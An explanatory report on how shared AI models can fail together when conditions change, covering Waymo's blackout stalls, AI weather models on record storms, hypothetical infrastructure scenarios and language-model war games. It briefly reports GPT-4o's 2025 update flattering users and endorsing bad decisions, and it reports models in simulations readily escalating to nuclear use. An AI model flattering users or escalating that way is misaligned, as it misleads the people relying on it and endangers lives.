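When the remote assistants fell behind, the city had to deal with the problem. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

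A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters heading to the substation where the blackout began had to move another stalled car so that more crews could get through. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because many cars were still on the streets. There had been a small warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times during another emergency and got no effective response.

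Within three days of the blackout, Waymo was sending its whole fleet an update that alerts the cars when a region has lost power, so that they proceed more decisively and request fewer human checks. It also added an alarm that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Both changes treat the fleet as one system, which the original procedure did not. But fewer checks give people fewer chances to catch mistakes, and if the software ever mishandles dark intersections in some new way, all the cars will make that mistake with less supervision.

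### What carries over to frontier models

The Epic model adds up a fixed list of numbers, and users had no way to enter the fact that an epidemic had begun. A frontier model is trained on far more varied data and can process news reports, so the size of the jump in sepsis alerts doesn't indicate how a frontier model would behave. The case does show that a shared model's output can change at many organisations within a few weeks without an attack or an outage. It can also take years to find out whether such a change is an error. Six years later, the published figures are still not enough to determine whether this one was.

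The Waymo case applies more directly to frontier AI models because it does not depend on the model being poor. It is a real example of the problem raised earlier, where one event makes many AI agents unsure and they all stop to consult a person at once. Even if a developer improved each agent's judgement of its own uncertainty, these requests could still overload the people who answer them.

The comparison with Waymo is weaker when the agents belong to different organisations. All of Waymo's cars depended on one team, whereas a thousand hospitals using the same frontier model would each have their own staff to handle its requests. One hospital's requests would not delay another's unless both relied on the supplier's support line or the same few specialists. Waymo could also locate and recall every car, while the developer of a language model has less control over how customers use it.

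### Other fleet stoppages in 2026

Driverless taxis stopped in groups several more times in 2026, but most of these events are weaker evidence about changed conditions.

On the evening of 31 March, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. and that nobody was hurt. The police blamed a "system failure", and the cause was still under investigation the next day, according to Reuters (2026). Neither account mentions anything unusual on the roads. So many cars stopping together suggests a fault in something they shared, such as a server or software, rather than a change in road conditions.

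On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). One car caught fire after driving over a lit firework (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The holiday crowd changed conditions for many cars at once, but running out of power is more a failure of planning than of perception or judgement. The city's mayor then asked the state to set standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*).

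In November, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). These encounters were not a simultaneous failure, but the cars share their software, so a weakness that appears in a few of them is a reason to restrict the whole fleet, as the order did.

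The closest parallel to the blackout came the next day, 18 November, when heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco Bay and several Waymo cars got stuck and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Five days later it stopped taking passengers before the next storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Withdrawing the fleet limits the damage if someone can forecast the event and people can manage without the service, as taxi passengers usually can. A hospital or an electricity grid that had come to depend on a model might not be able to manage without it.

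More of these events are likely. By August, Waymo was putting cars into 15 US cities, where they kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### Joint failures with other causes

Some of the best-known joint failures of AI and software had nothing to do with changed conditions.

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively and endorsed bad decisions and unfounded doubts. This was a correlated failure, because it affected conversations all over the world at once, but it was caused by a change to the model rather than a change in conditions. OpenAI blamed its training, including a new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It began restoring the previous version within days, which solved the problem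 because that version still suited the conditions.

The outages of November 2026 were probably separate failures, although they looked connected. Within about a week, customers of the bank JPMorgan Chase had trouble with their accounts, Microsoft's email service went down, United Airlines delayed flights, and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, halted departures nationwide. Many people suspected AI agents or hackers. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, found separate explanations. Chase blamed an internal software bug, the FAA blamed a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment, and Microsoft blamed a months-old bug combined with heavier traffic and reduced capacity.

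That week brought nearly six million problem reports in the United States, the most in a year. Yet the 30 days up to then had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. Independent failures sometimes cluster, so one bad week is not enough to show a common cause. AI may still have contributed indirectly. Walker notes that organisations were hurrying to patch their software because AI models had become so good at finding flaws, and hurried patches can break things.

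Microsoft's outage resembled the Waymo blackout in one way. Microsoft's servers became overloaded during recovery, much as Waymo's remote assistants fell behind and the waiting cars made traffic worse. Such queues also form in systems without AI.

### How to tell the causes apart

Distribution shift is a more likely cause than a bad update or an outage when the same version kept running and producing output, and the trouble appeared where and when conditions changed. Problems from a bad update appear just after a release, and an outage stops the service altogether. Wong's team could argue for distribution shift because they measured time from the first COVID-19 case. The number of alerts was steady for weeks before that date and rose after it.

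| Incident | Change to the system | Change in conditions | Likely description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis alerts, 2020 | None reported | New disease, different patients | Distribution shift, with no proof of more errors |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | New version | None needed to explain it | Bad update |
| Waymo, December 2025 | None reported | Blackout | Shared shock that overloaded the fallback |
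| Apollo Go, March 2026 | Unknown | None reported | Shared fault, cause not established |
| US outages, November 2026 | Bugs and patches in most cases | Heavier traffic in some | Separate outages close together |

To show that a model failed, and not only that its output changed, a study must compare the output with the correct answers. The sepsis study lacked this comparison. The categories can also overlap. For example, if a patch works well until traffic increases, the update and the changed conditions are both causes of the failure.

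### Why incident records may miss distribution shift

Most incident records describe what people saw. The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving commercial robots, labels the flood stoppage of November 2026 a "malfunction", a word it might also use for a broken sensor. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026), describes a system failure and its effects. Such descriptions are enough to count incidents, but not to tell whether a bad update or a change on the roads caused them.

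People who see a failure are often too busy to record it. San Francisco's transport agency warned that its figures for the blackout were far too low, because staff put running buses and trains ahead of paperwork. The agency had also designed its records for running services, not for studying driverless cars.

Companies hold better data but may not release it. At a hearing in January 2026, Waymo treated the number of stoppages as confidential (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026), but it published the total three weeks later. In February the city still did not have data on how long each stoppage lasted or where it happened, which it would need to assess how the stalled cars affected emergency routes.

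These failures were unusually visible. People film a stalled taxi that blocks a street, and nurses complain when alerts keep interrupting them. Nobody has an obvious reason to report an error that produces fewer alerts, or an answer that is plausible but outdated. There seems to be no comparably documented public case of a frontier language model failing at many organisations because conditions changed. Such failures may be rare, since frontier models are more adaptable than a 2018 sepsis score. They may also be hard to find, because each organisation sees only its own errors. Someone would have to pool records from many customers to notice that the same error had begun everywhere in the same week.

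## Which disasters have been proposed for infrastructure, health care and software?

No one has documented a frontier model failing at many organisations because conditions changed, so the larger disasters that people describe are hypothetical. The best-supported scenario is about weather forecasting, because researchers have tested AI models on storms stronger than any in their training data. Scenarios about power grids, food supplies and government advice have much less evidence, and several depend on AI controlling things that people still control in 2026.

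### Two sources of scenarios

In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Arnold and Toner (2021) told short fictional stories about AI going wrong. They sorted the failures into three types. Robustness failures, which include distribution shift, happen when unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. In an assurance failure, people can't adequately monitor or control the system. They based most of the stories on real incidents and used only technology that existed in 2021 or soon would. Most of the stories concern one company's system, so they are better at showing how an error does harm than how many systems fail together.

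*The AI resilience challenge*, a report that Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published in November 2026, covers two ways AI systems can fail together, which Cueto (2026) describes in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*. The first is concentration, where many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. A thousand hospitals using one model would be an example. The second is correlation, where apparently separate systems share data, design or ways of deciding, and so fail in similar ways even without a common provider, as when two developers' models make the same mistake.

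The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It examines possible weaknesses and does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out. As an insurer, Zurich has good reason to study correlation, because it can cover many customers only if they don't all claim at once. But it also sells protection against the risks it describes, and it would benefit if governments shared the largest losses, an option the report raises. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker with similar interests, gives much the same warning, according to Insurance Business's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

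Insurers seem less alarmed. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that several insurers were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions.

### Forecasting a storm stronger than any on record

Weather services have long made forecasts by solving the equations of physics for the whole atmosphere. An AI weather model instead learns from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over the next six or twelve hours, and repeats that step to forecast further ahead. These models run at least 10,000 times faster, and weather services are starting to use them operationally. Most of the leading ones learned from the same dataset, ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European forecasting centre ECMWF. They are specialised systems and not frontier models, but they offer a rare chance to test how a model performs when an event exceeds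 everything in its training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran that test on an AI model called FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). Tropical cyclones, also called hurricanes or typhoons, are ranked by strength from Category 1 to Category 5, the strongest. The team trained one version of the model on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every sample containing a tropical storm of about Category 3 or stronger, a quarter of the data. For a third, they removed a random quarter but kept the strong storms, to check whether having less data mattered by itself. They trained each version five times from different random starting values, then used all of them to forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

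The two versions trained on data that included strong storms did fairly well, though they underestimated the storms somewhat. The version trained without strong storms failed. When a forecast began with a weak storm, the predicted strengthening almost stopped near the limit of the training data. When it began with a storm already past that limit, the model predicted weakening. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a Category 3 storm, but the storm reached Category 5, and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

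Ordinary testing would have missed this weakness because all three versions were about equally accurate on everyday weather, weaker storms and the paths of the strongest storms. Running several copies would not have helped either, because none of the five separately trained copies realistically forecast the storms' peak strength.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions on data that left out strong storms in either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific but kept them elsewhere. These versions did much better on Category 5 storms in the ocean whose strong storms had been left out. Such a model may therefore be less likely to fail on a storm that breaks a regional record than on one with no precedent anywhere. Training on storms outside the tropics with equally low central pressure did not help, probably because they form in a different way.

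FourCastNet is an older model, and the experiment removed storms that a model in service would have seen. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) instead compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on real local records for heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020. The AI models were generally more accurate over all weather, but the physics-based model was more accurate on the records at nearly every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. They tended to forecast temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold.

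Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models' forecasts of records correlated with one another. They took this as a sign that the models err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. But two forecasts that correctly predict the same records will correlate even if their errors are unrelated, so the models' shared tendency to underestimate extremes is better evidence of a common weakness.

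Newer AI models seem to have closed much of the gap. Zhang's team studied models that give a single forecast, whereas probabilistic models give a range of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that such models beat ECMWF's physics-based range of forecasts on extreme heat, including records, in every region they examined. They argue that earlier tests compared single forecasts that estimate different quantities. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 44°C, and the record is 43°C. A model that minimises expected squared error will forecast 41°C, which is below the record, even if it has the odds exactly right.

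Two members of Zhang's team told Physics World (2026) that they suspect probabilistic models have similar limits. The new results count against this for heat, but storm strength remains a problem. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues studied 178 tropical cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). In about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, the best AI model predicted the location better than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. But it and another AI model underestimated peak winds, which the physics-based forecasts predicted more accurately. This bias may come from data the two models share, since ERA5 also understates the strongest cyclone winds. Further training on more detailed data did not remove it.

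### How an underestimated storm could become a disaster

Suppose a storm stronger than any since 1979 approaches a crowded coast where forecasters in several countries rely on AI models trained on ERA5. Harm would develop in steps, and people could intervene at each one.

1. The models learn from data that contain no such storm. Developers could add simulated ones. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona and produced a storm with a path like Hurricane Sandy's but a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes an AI system that generated rainstorms more extreme than those in its training data, so AI models are not always confined to what they have seen.
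2. Five days before landfall, the AI models agree on a Category 3 storm and correctly predict where it will land. A physics-based forecast could reveal that the storm will be much stronger. Zhang recommends running both kinds of model, according to heise's *Conventional weather models predict extreme events better than AI models*.
3. Forecasters have to decide which forecast to believe. If the AI models have been more accurate for years, they may dismiss the physics-based one. A rule that officials must prepare for the worse forecast would prevent this, at the cost of more false alarms.
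4. Satellites and aircraft measure the storm as it strengthens. The new measurements may not correct the AI forecasts, because the models could predict weakening from any starting point beyond their experience, as FourCastNet did. But people can see how strong the storm already is and issue warnings on that basis, with less time left to act.
5. Officials evacuate only the areas that a Category 3 storm would flood. Planning for a storm one category stronger than forecast would add a margin.
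6. The sea floods districts where people stayed. Rescuers and hospitals can still save lives, unless the storm has also cut the roads and the power.

The second safeguard is strong today, because ECMWF still runs its physics-based models. The leading AI models also start from a description of the current atmosphere that physics-based systems produce, so weather services cannot simply switch those systems off. The danger would increase if they cut spending on physics-based forecasts because the AI models did better in almost every ordinary week.

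### Code that related models write, review and test

AI is used much more in software development than in running power grids. Ghanem divides software security work into three jobs: a builder writes the code, a defender reviews and monitors it, and a breaker attacks it to find flaws. AI systems can now do all three. In a 2025 contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws, plus 18 previously unknown ones in real open-source software.

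The scenario begins when related models write, review and test code, and share a blind spot. One model writes the same flaw into many companies' products, a second approves it, and a third never tries the input that would expose it. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine older models, which made broadly the same kinds of error. Having a separate organisation check the code does not solve the problem, because both organisations can license the same model. They can do so and still meet the industry standard IEEE 1012, which calls a checker independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer.

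A shared flaw may have no effect until conditions change. For example, some older non-AI systems count the seconds since 1970 in a signed 32-bit number, which will overflow in all of them at once on 19 January 2038. Distribution shift affects defensive software more directly, because such software learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. If a crisis sends most office staff home to work, normal activity changes for thousands of organisations in the same week. Written requirements can also go out of date. If a new law makes them wrong, a program may still pass a review and tests based on them.

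The fallback is conventional tools and human programmers, but the programmers are a less dependable safeguard than they seem. In a study that Ghanem cites, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. A reviewer who reads a model's assessment before forming an opinion is also not fully independent of the model.

Experiments have shown that models share coding errors, but no one has tested the hypothesis that models that build, defend and break software fail together. The best guide to the possible scale is a 2024 incident that did not involve AI, in which a faulty update to a security product disabled about 8.5 million devices. The Zurich report uses it to illustrate shared dependence. The cause was a bad update rather than a change in conditions, but a dormant flaw in equally common software could affect as many machines.

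### Hospitals in a new epidemic

A model that many hospitals use for triage (deciding which patients to treat first) could misjudge a new disease, rating its early symptoms as minor because they usually were in its training data. Hospitals would then send similar patients home in the same weeks, and those patients would infect others. The hospitals would have to fall back on doctors and laboratory tests, but both run short in an epidemic.

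The closest real event is the rise in sepsis alerts in 2020, though nobody measured whether the extra alerts were wrong, and the model only advised staff. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) describes a future agent that a vendor could build to run triage and patient flow for a whole hospital by itself. In this scenario, the agent treats easy cases before critical ones because that gets more patients through. The cause is a wrong goal rather than distribution shift, but an epidemic could make the failure far more dangerous. Treating easy cases first mostly causes delays when there are enough beds, but during a shortage it can decide who gets one.

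Arnold and Toner imagine that millions of Americans use a phone app to check their skin for cancer. Its developer trained and tested it mainly on people in northern Europe, and it is much less accurate on dark skin. Years later, researchers notice thousands of extra late-stage diagnoses among Black patients, and by then hundreds of people have died. The app's users differ from its training data from the start, so there is no sudden shock. Doctors are the fallback, but people who get a reassuring answer never see one. Unlike the sepsis alerts, these errors would not overload anyone, so nobody would have an immediate reason to complain.

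### Power, water and telecommunications

The CSET brief describes two hypothetical blackouts involving a utility whose software starts and stops power stations according to predicted profits. In the first, an engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, showing far too much electricity on the grid. The software shuts down several large plants within seconds, and the region loses power. In the second, an unprecedented heat wave raises electricity prices sharply. The software ramps the plants up and down to profit from the prices until dozens of turbines fail in the fifth week. Arnold and Toner class this as a specification failure because the software did not account for wear on the machines, although the flaw only became apparent in unfamiliar weather.

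Each story involves one utility. The damage would be worse if several utilities ran the same software and relied on the same feed, because they would all shut down plants together. A physical check could prevent the first blackout. A real surplus of electricity raises the frequency of the alternating current, so if the data showed a surplus but the frequency was normal, the software could wait for a person to review the decision. If a blackout still happened, the fallback would be reserve plants and the engineers who restart the grid.

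Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, go further and suggest that a mistake in a decentralised grid run by AI could bring society to a complete halt. They study agents that affect one another, a situation closer to the Flash Crash than to a shared model meeting new conditions. Both works rely on argument and report no experiment on a grid. In 2026 human operators generally still supervise large grids from control rooms, so these scenarios assume a degree of automatic control that mostly does not exist yet.

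No one seems to have proposed an equally detailed scenario for shared models at water plants or telephone companies. A blackout would still disrupt some water and phone service, because pumps need electricity and mobile phone masts have only limited backup power.

### Transport after an earthquake or flood

With navigation apps, the right answer can change while the input looks the same. Arnold and Toner describe a wildfire near Los Angeles in which a truck blocks a motorway. The apps detect little traffic on nearby side roads and send drivers there. The roads are empty because people have evacuated the area, and the fire then traps the cars. An empty road is a good route on an ordinary day, but after an earthquake or flood it may be empty because a bridge has collapsed or the road is under water.

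The shared component is a handful of apps that guide most drivers. Police can close roads, drivers can see smoke or water, and an app company can block an entire district when asked. These fallbacks take time, and a large earthquake would also damage the phone network that carries the warnings and the app's updates.

In another of the CSET stories, a maker of driverless taxis sends its whole fleet an update that makes the cars brake for human faces. Posters of Bruce Springsteen then appear on city buses, and taxis that stop short near them cause thousands of collisions. The accident depends on both a bad update and a change on the streets. Real driverless taxis have so far mostly failed by stopping, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout. That incident was milder than the one in the story, and the harm from shared driving errors after an earthquake is still hypothetical.

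### Food and supply chains in a sudden shortage

Food has attracted less detailed work. Business Quarter mentions operational planning, which could include ordering food, as one place where the Zurich report's correlation mechanism matters. Suppose several supermarket chains use models that learned in ordinary years to treat a jump in sales as a lasting rise in demand. A major port closes, shoppers stock up, and all the models order extra at once. Suppliers then receive orders for far more food than people can eat. The largest chains get most of the stock, and small shops and food banks run out.

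Human buyers could override the orders, shops could limit purchases per customer, and governments could release any food reserves they have. This scenario is speculation from a general mechanism, and no incident or experiment supports it. Shoppers and human buyers also hoard without AI, so a shared model would add to the harm only by making the orders faster or more alike.

### Government advice from a few models

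*AI in Government* (prue, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that economic analysis, intelligence and infrastructure management could all make similar errors because their AI systems share designs and training data. Its main example is a diplomatic standoff that drifts towards war, which prue calls "somewhat absurd and imperfect". A domestic crisis, such as a new epidemic, is easier to picture. A health ministry, a finance ministry and a dozen regional governments might ask the same few models whether to close schools. If the models rely too much on how COVID-19 spread, all of these bodies could get the same poor advice.

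Agreement between models would then look like confirmation to an official. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes this danger for groups of AI agents in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a yes-or-no question has even odds, and each model is right 80% of the time. If three independent models agree, they have about a 98% chance of being right. If the three always give the same answer, the chance is still 80%.

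If all regions follow the same advice, they also lose the chance to compare the results of different policies and correct mistakes within weeks. The government can then fall back on its own experts, provided that they reach a view before they read the model's advice.

This concern rests on an argument, supported by the experiments on shared errors between models. It is unclear how often officials in 2026 let a model's advice settle an important question. But unlike automatic control of a grid, this kind of dependence requires no new equipment and can grow without a formal decision.

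### Ordinary accidents or catastrophes?

A sceptic could accept all of these scenarios and still call them ordinary accidents. Apart from its weapons scenarios, the CSET brief describes blackouts, collisions, a cloud of chlorine from one factory and hundreds of deaths from missed cancers. Societies recover from events like these. The Zurich report's most serious category covers systemic risks whose size and causes people can hardly determine in advance, but a country may still recover within a year from a loss that is too large to insure.

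A catastrophe would have to be far larger, or cause damage that people could not undo for many years. The table gives rough conditions for each scenario.

| Scenario | Scale it would need | What would make it hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated storm | A direct hit on a huge population that has not evacuated | Mass deaths |
| Shared software flaw | Essential services down in many countries for weeks | Lost records with no clean backup, or wrecked machinery |
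| Hospital triage | The same errors in many countries through a whole epidemic wave | Wide spread of a deadly disease before anyone notices |
| Power | Several large grids down for weeks | Destroyed turbines and transformers |
| Transport | Blocked evacuations in many cities at once | Mass deaths, since roads themselves usually reopen |
| Food | Months of shortage in places without reserves | Famine |
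| Government advice | Many governments following the same harmful policy | Policies with permanent effects, or a war |

The storm could kill the most people in a single event, but it strikes one region, and the rest of the world can send help. The software flaw might cause few immediate deaths, but it could leave no unaffected region to send help. The harm from either depends heavily on how long the disruption lasts. Hospitals have generators for a blackout of a day or two, but few could cope with one that lasted a month.

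These accidents are most likely to become a catastrophe if several happen together, because each sector's backup plans depend on another sector. Hospitals need electricity, repair crews need roads, and both need working software. In a small example from San Francisco, a stalled taxi got in the way of firefighters heading to the burning substation. An earthquake or a severe epidemic could test models in several sectors during the same week, and nobody seems to have measured how they would fail together. Cueto cites the closest figure, which comes from a study by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics of how the Fortune 100 companies describe their own risks. Compared with 2019, the companies name 24% more cases in which one risk leads to another, and their growing use of AI is one of the main reasons.

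## Could shared models misjudge a military crisis in the same way?

Related models could in principle misjudge a military crisis in the same way, but nobody seems to have measured whether they would. Since 2024, researchers have run language models through many war games, which show how readily the models escalate and how much their choices differ. But the scenarios have no agreed right answers, so the games don't show how often models misjudge the same situation.

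### Why a real crisis would be unfamiliar

Confrontations between great powers are rare, and every one since 1945 has ended without nuclear use. A model's training data covers them extensively, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 involved no drones, cyberattacks or AI-written intelligence summaries. Developers also can't test a model in a real confrontation. John Shanahan, a retired US general, argues in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current simulation fully captures nuclear command during a real crisis. He considers war games crucial but insufficient.

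Suppose a satellite fails during a dispute over an island, and two rival states put their forces on alert. Staff officers on each side ask a model whether the other side is preparing to attack. If both models tend to mistake defensive moves for preparations to attack, both staffs will recommend mobilising, and each mobilisation will look to the other side like proof of a planned attack. If only one side misreads the situation, the other can still hold back and explain itself. However, if both models leaned too far towards restraint, their shared error would make an accidental war less likely.

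The argument also depends on the rivals' models being related. American and Chinese officers are unlikely to give military secrets to each other's commercial systems, so any similarity between their models would have to come from overlapping public training data or from openly released models. Allies could more easily use the same model. If it gave them the same answer, they could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation, as ministries might in a domestic crisis.

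### Flash war

In a flash war, a term that echoes the Flash Crash, automated military systems react to each other's actions faster than people can respond. One country's system might falsely detect an attack and strike back. The other country's system would then respond to that real strike, and the fighting could escalate before anyone finds out how it began.

A flash war requires systems to interact, but it does not require distribution shift. Two unrelated systems could escalate against each other while each followed its rules exactly. An unfamiliar event or a broken sensor might cause the first false detection. A shared misjudgement, by contrast, can develop over days while people approve every step. Requiring human approval would slow or stop a flash war, but it would help less against a shared misjudgement if the people giving approval all consulted similar models.

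### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile and then four more. It had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engine flames. The failure resembled distribution shift, even though Oko was not a machine-learning model. Its designers had not prepared it for this input.

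The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a false alarm. Instead of immediately passing the warning up the chain of command, he waited for other evidence of an attack, and none arrived. It is uncertain whether he prevented a war, since the satellites were only one part of the warning system and his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

Independent evidence was also important in other false alarms. On 9 November 1979, US missile crews prepared to launch after a warning of a massive Soviet strike (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* compares four incidents, each of which probably lasted less than ten minutes. In three of them, officers decided not to respond because satellites showed no sign of a massive attack, but in the fourth the satellites were wrong.

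A second language model trained on much the same text would be a poorer check than a different kind of sensor. Time is also short, and according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), the procedures for assessing a warning have to be "almost automatic", which leaves little chance to notice an error. The 1983 alarm shows how an unfamiliar input can cause an automated system to fail and how a person can catch the mistake, but it affected only one side, so it doesn't show how two rivals' systems could fail together.

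### War games with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight fictional nations over 14 days. In each game, a single language model played all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions ranging from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. All five models tested, now obsolete, escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated later. In games that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 took nuclear action about 0.2% of the time, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training took nuclear action about 7% of the time.

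Because all the nations in each game ran on the same model, these games resemble a world in which rivals share one. But Rivera and colleagues ran no games with a mixture of models, so we can't tell from the results whether sharing a model made escalation worse.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the game that began without a conflict, using one small model with little safety training. Average escalation fell by 48% when they reduced the randomness of the model's output, and by 57% when they instructed it to consider de-escalation before acting. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. Their results also suggest that two staffs using the same model could get quite different advice if they set it up differently.

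#### Games between frontier models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

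Each model also played one game against itself. The game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and shows of force. Games with the same model on both sides can therefore escalate quickly or stay restrained. These were single games in different crises, so it's unclear how much of the difference was due to the model and how much to the situation.

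In Payne's games, models also made something close to a shared misjudgement. In several games with deadlines, GPT-5.2 held back for many turns and then escalated sharply near the end. Claude and Gemini, which come from different developers, both extrapolated from its earlier restraint and predicted a milder move than it made. This resembles distribution shift, since a pattern that had lasted for most of the game no longer applied. Payne describes these episodes but gives no rate of joint error, and human players might have made the same mistake.

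#### One decision, nine models

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in a game between a nuclear-armed state and a rival that could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory. Each model was told that its leaders expected to win, but nothing about casualties or ethics. The table shows how often each model launched when its side was already certain to win without a launch.

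| Model | Launched, English prompt | Launched, Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% |

Four models from American, French and Chinese companies launched in all 30 of their English runs. The agreement across developers is striking, but it may not reflect a shared error, because the prompt told the models to win and launching made winning certain.

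The language a model reasons in seemed to matter more than the language of the question. In a separate test with an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched 93% of the time when Touchent told it to reason in English and 37% of the time when he told it to reason in Japanese. The same model could therefore give two governments different advice because their staffs work in different languages.

#### The same question asked again

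*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios, varying which nuclear-armed state was seeking advice. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended use less than 2% of the time.

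On average, models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect the countries' real doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike had less effect than changing the country, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% of them it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Copies of one model may therefore give different advice on identical questions, which weakens the assumption that everyone using the model will get the same advice. A staff could make the answers more consistent by reducing the randomness of the output, but this wouldn't ensure that they were right.

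### Do models agree about the same crisis?

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) measured how much six models agreed with one another in four simulated crises, including disputes over Taiwan and the Arctic. The models received the same briefings and lists of actions that groups of MBA students had used. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the six models scored 0.41, or 0.39 with the students included. These figures imply a score of roughly 0.34 between a typical model and the students, so the models agreed with one another only slightly more than with the students. Agreement among the models fell in the second round, as the crises developed.

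The models' written reasons were more alike than their choices. All six stressed stability and cooperation and rarely reasoned in openly adversarial terms. This could be a shared blind spot if an opponent were hostile, though business students are not an ideal standard for judging it.

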